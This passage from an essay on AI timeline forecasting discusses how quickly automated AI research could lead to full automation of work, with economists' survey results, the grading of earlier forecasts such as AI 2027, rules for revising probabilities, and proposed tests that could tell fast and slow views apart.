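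In the worked case, the order of automation links the date of SAR to the lag after it. If AI can't automate research until it can do most other jobs, SAR comes late but the rest follows quickly. SAR comes earlier if AI research is unusually easy to automate, but more jobs then remain to be automated afterwards. A forecaster who moves SAR from 2030 to 2027 because AI has become excellent at coding, but not at much else, should probably lengthen the cognitive lag a little.

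### Adoption after a breakthrough

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, but to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. In their account, the slowest stage is reorganising work, which takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering.

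Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, they gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever it was needed and arranged the building around the flow of work, which also required different training, hiring and labour law. This took about forty years. Narayanan expects companies that try to use AI agents as drop-in replacements for employees to be similarly disappointed.

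The comparison with electric motors is a good reason to expect existing firms to adopt AI slowly, but it may not hold for new firms. A forecaster on the Metaculus hub expects companies built around AI to displace older competitors over several years. They also note that jobs processing photographs fell by half between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made the work nearly obsolete. Even at that speed, cutting a workforce by nine-tenths takes almost seventeen years. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't help to redesign factories, AI that could run a research programme might well help to reorganise a business.

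Narayanan defends the framework as a guide unless some discontinuity occurs, and his example of a discontinuity is AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Someone who expects SAR to set off an intelligence explosion can therefore accept everything he says about electricity and still reject a lag of decades. His argument is also about actual replacement, so it isn't a reason to delay a forecast of full automation itself.

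### What economists expect

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, analyses answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Several of its authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

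Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, at a cost and reliability matching people's:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
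- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States, first taking all scenarios into account and then assuming the rapid one. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62% at the time.

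| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Even the AI experts' growth forecast of 5.3% is far below the 30% discussed by some writers on explosive growth. Economists thought labour force participation would fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress was slow, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute about 4 percentage points of the 7-point decline in the rapid scenario, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

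The medians don't show how much uncertainty there is in the forecasts. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a 14% probability that participation would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their modest growth forecasts, citing the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts for 2030 are consistent with the probabilities they gave the three scenarios. Weighting their median growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% by those probabilities (39%, 47% and 14%) gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast.

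By the same arithmetic, an earlier SAR would change these forecasts only a little. If economists raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% and kept everything else in proportion, their growth forecast for 2030 would rise only from 2.5% to 2.8%. A second panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### Whether the economic forecasts fit the capabilities

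In the rapid scenario, machines are better than people at most work by 2030 and cost no more. The economists forecast that by 2050, in this scenario, AI will have removed about one in fifteen people from the workforce, and labour will still earn 45% of national income, compared with about 55% in 2025. This forecast can be right only if adoption is very slow, new jobs replace most of the old ones, or the remaining tasks need a lot of people.

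The weak-link model helps explain the growth figures. The economists' forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. The model's formula gives a similar gain, 19%, when cognitive labour becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. So the economists' answers would make sense if they were imagining AI that had mastered office work but not physical work. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress on robots.

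But the economists' forecasts for particular kinds of work don't fit that explanation. With rapid progress, they expect blue-collar workers to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar workers stay at about a fifth. Most AI forecasters expect nearly the reverse, since in the scenario AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk by 2030. Economists may think that cheaper office work will create more demand for it, or they may be extending the long decline of factory jobs. The survey displayed historical charts prominently next to the questions, so past data probably influenced them.

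Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it will be. For growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty. The 16% could include some disagreement about capabilities. One respondent might take the "rapid" scenario to mean very good software and clumsy robots, while another imagines an intelligence explosion. The calculation would count their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

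AI researchers' answers show a similar gap, with full automation of labour coming more than fifty years after machines can do every task. Both groups seem to find it easier to imagine a very capable machine than an economy without workers. This could reflect sound judgement about institutions or a failure to think through what the capabilities would mean. The economists at least gave reasons and cited real history, but none of the technologies in that history could do most of the work of its own adoption.

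In October 2026, Metaculus' median forecasts were that American employment would be 1% higher than in 2025 by 2027, 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. The government's projections, which don't account for advanced AI, show growth of about 3% over a decade, so the forecasters expect roughly 7% fewer jobs than they might without advanced AI. They also expect the working week to be nearly two hours shorter by 2035. If it is now about 38 hours, the two declines together would reduce total hours worked by around 9%.

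On another Metaculus question, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032. A 4% fall in employment by 2035 is compatible with that, partly because a system can meet the question's criteria without being able to do every job, and three years is little time for adoption. Different people may also have answered the two questions. The median can also be small even when a large loss is quite likely. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that employment falls by 30% and a 70% chance that it falls by about 2%, the median is a fall of about 2% but the average is more than 10%.

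One forecaster on the hub expected many jobs to remain in 2030 because a person would still have to do some essential part of them, and because cheaper services would attract more customers. By 2035, the same forecaster expected AI to have improved so much that these effects would no longer be enough to protect those jobs. Metaculus has also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving at about its 2026 level. It plans to compare those answers with the main forecasts in a later update, which would show how much of the expected fall in employment depends on further improvements in AI.

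## How earlier forecasts and revisions held up

Nobody can score a forecast of full automation yet, but many of the same forecasters have made predictions about benchmarks, time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and some of these can now be scored. Judging a forecaster by them means scoring the short-term predictions, then working out how much the results should affect our trust in the forecast of full automation.

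### Eighteen months of predictions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders with 18 months of results. Almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public the most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

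The formal forecasts he scored come mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
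| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a path halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a steady number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that goes from 10% to 20% in a year reaches 40% two years later if it keeps adding ten points a year, but 56% if its odds keep growing at the same rate.

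Scoring the forecasts in October 2026 is slightly unfair to the slow ones, because a prediction for the end of the year could already have been proven too low, but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was still open and may turn out to be too high. The misses also aren't independent, since better reasoning models raise scores in both maths and programming.

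Even so, forecasts from January 2026 show the same error. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores one forecaster's predictions five months early and reports that the forecast for the 50% time horizon looked too conservative by March.

Earlier forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

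The survey's answer of 2054 was strange because it came 12 years after its date for HLMI, when machines were supposed to be able to do every task. A miss of 28 years is a good reason to distrust the survey's other dates. But it is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the work of surgeons and truck drivers, because computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train AI on.

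Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the milestone forecasts from AI Impacts' 2016 survey to be about right overall. Forecasts from the 2022 survey were less accurate, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached some milestones within months that respondents had expected to take years. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that entrants in a Metaculus tournament with prize money had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

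Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August, this anonymous website had graded five prominent predictions and counted four as misses, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Todd's approach would treat that one as a modest delay, because AI was writing over 80% of code at Amodei's own company by May 2026. Measuring the delay is more useful for forecasting dates than grading hits and misses, but Todd's rule might not work over longer periods. It would turn a leader's "two years" into anything from two to six, and Todd's 18 months of data can't test that.

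### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated each measure's pace of progress relative to the scenario, then averaged the results by category. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

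The result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the forecasters didn't want those to dominate the result.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, 32 to 51 months after publication. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the revised forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

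Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of the trajectory the forecasters had meant to publish, but only 66% of the pace of the one on their graph, which contained an error.

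The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. One of the project's forecasters explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speedup. METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario. The forecasters then decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that AI had only reached that level by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project (2026) concedes that the grade was arguably too harsh.

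Todd, citing the project's August update, puts the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. At 80%, takeoff would occur from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. By November, the project thought AI's contribution to progress, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, uplift had gone from the project's worst prediction to one of its best, partly because AI improved and partly because METR had measured uplift better. Because the data are so uncertain, this grade shouldn't change anyone's forecast much.

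### How much a good score is worth

Even excellent forecasters have mostly shown their skill over short periods. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but full automation may be decades away.

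A more direct test comes from a survey by the AI Digest, for which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
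| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On FrontierMath, these respondents did far better than Todd, who made his forecast later and predicted a lower score for a later year. Within the survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. This evidence gives no reason to think that people with short timelines understand AI better, or to prefer a forecast of 2030 to one of 2050 because the forecaster predicted benchmarks well.

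People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ by decades partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people.

A long-range model can also get most of its inputs right and still produce a badly wrong forecast. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors came close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a fourfold gain and the true rate a 243-fold gain. Her 30% estimate came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which progress was unusually slow. Anyone checking her model after two years would have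 learned more from that input than from the average of all the inputs.

#### From benchmarks to jobs

The forecasts that were too low were mostly about what AI can do on well-defined tasks. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This doesn't favor the fast view or the slow one, because both implied it.

AI revenue and use at work, which are intermediate measures between AI's capability and its effect on jobs, grew faster than most people expected. But $100 billion in revenue is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, so AI revenue could multiply several times before economists noticed it in growth figures. Public concern rose much less than the AI Digest's respondents expected, and some respondents with the highest forecasts had expected AI to affect jobs sooner.

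The oldest failed forecast in the ledger was that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Its failure shows the danger of assuming that AI will replace an occupation once it can perform one of the occupation's skills, although one well-known mistake doesn't show how often that assumption fails. Too few forecasts of large job losses have resolved to show whether people who predict benchmark results well also predict employment well.

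Strong benchmark results may not carry over to real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that agents' 80% time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress on real work in the same year.

### Revisions that nobody should see coming

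Most of the forecasters whom FutureSearch follows had been moving their dates earlier since 2023, before the shift to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

FutureSearch applies a standard test to forecast revisions. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should revise now. The FutureSearch writer then admits to having a fair idea of which way the next revision will go.

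Strictly, it's the average revision that should be unpredictable. If $p$ is the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date, then

$$p_{\text{now}} = \text{average of } p_{\text{next}}.$$

The forecaster in the earlier worked update gave the fast view a 35% probability and SAR a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If SAR arrives by then, she should raise the fast view to 79%, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 15%. She will probably have to lower it, since there is a 69% chance that SAR won't arrive by then. But the drop would be 20 points and the rise would be 44, so the two balance when weighted by their probabilities, and she has no reason to change her forecast today.

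Predictable revisions to a median date aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median ten years away, will move the median a year later after every year without it. It's better to test the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but few forecasters publish that regularly.

The same principle limits how much a forecast should move in total. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the squares of all the changes in a probability, up to the day the question resolves, add up on average to

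$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the starting probability. Starting from 20%, this is 0.16. Going from 20% to 35% uses up 0.0225, so three such rises and three falls back to 20% would use most of it and leave the forecaster exactly where she started. Ryan Greenblatt's move from 15% to almost 30% used only about a sixth of his. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who made a major update after METR's assessment had previously made a mistake, but one large move is well within what this rule allows.

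Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too little to new evidence. If Todd kept up his habit of splitting the difference between two trends, each new model would beat his forecast, and he would revise it only part of the way each time. Averaging the trends was reasonable when he couldn't tell which would continue, but it became less so with each result that fit the faster one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025.

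Forecasts that swing back and forth suggest that forecasters are reacting too much to recent news. Wiblin points out that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop in 2025 even though it was exactly on the existing trend. Forecasters who moved their dates later because of that disappointment were probably overreacting. But METR's trial that year was real evidence for a later date, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because it had built a better model. Since forecasters react to the same few events, FutureSearch's chart provides only about three independent observations, which is too few to show that forecasters as a group use a bad method.

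Wiblin's reading of the AECI shows how a forecaster can avoid revising too much. In July 2026, he thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably jumped ahead because it was so large, and not because progress had permanently sped up, since Anthropic's next model had returned to the old rate. He expected a similar jump whenever a company trained a new biggest-ever model. But he warned that he had only two data points, two months apart, and that nobody should be shocked if progress sped up again with the next release. METR's data on unreleased models later suggested that progress had sped up again.

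### Predictions that could separate the two views

A useful test has a question on which the fast and slow views strongly disagree, a date, and a rule for deciding the result. A good example is *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided, and lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

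Some predictions due at the end of 2026 won't do much to settle how fast automation will come. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year by then. Anthropic was already earning around $65 billion a year in September, but high revenue is also compatible with slow automation. The AI Futures Project also ran a survey in January on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion in 2026. Of these, uplift bears most directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

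The tests in the table should be more informative. The AECI figures are projections at two rates, the old trend of 13.6 points a year and METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace.

| Date | Test | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 80% time horizon on coding tasks | About three working weeks, as in *AI 2027* | Hours, not weeks |
| October 2027 | Rise in Anthropic's best AECI score over the year | 26 points or more | About 14 points |
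| End of 2027 | SAR at the leading company | Likely | Unlikely |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | Met with little human help | Missed, or met only under close supervision |
| End of 2028 | AI that can build its own successor | Likely; Jack Clark gives 60% | Unlikely |
| End of 2030 | Robots that can help in any home or factory | Possible | Still limited to some homes and tasks |

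The time-horizon test comes first but may never give a result, because METR's existing tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The AECI test is better, provided Anthropic publishes the scores of its unreleased models. A result near 20 points would not rule out either view.

The SAR and successor tests require someone to judge what a company's AI could do without its researchers. OpenAI's target also takes judgment to assess. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims "strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, but a model could contribute to both without replacing anyone. Forecasters should agree now on how much human help would count as failure. They should also agree on a definition of a deliberate slowdown, so that believers in the fast view can't blame every missed date on one.

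None of the tests before 2030 covers physical work, and it will take a long time to tell the views apart using employment figures, since Metaculus forecasters expect American employment to have barely changed by 2030. Small experiments could give earlier evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs. Andon Labs, which tests AI in real settings, has put two businesses under AI management, and Wiblin follows both. A café in Stockholm went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and a shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. If businesses like these began to make money against human competitors, Wiblin would take it as a major sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.
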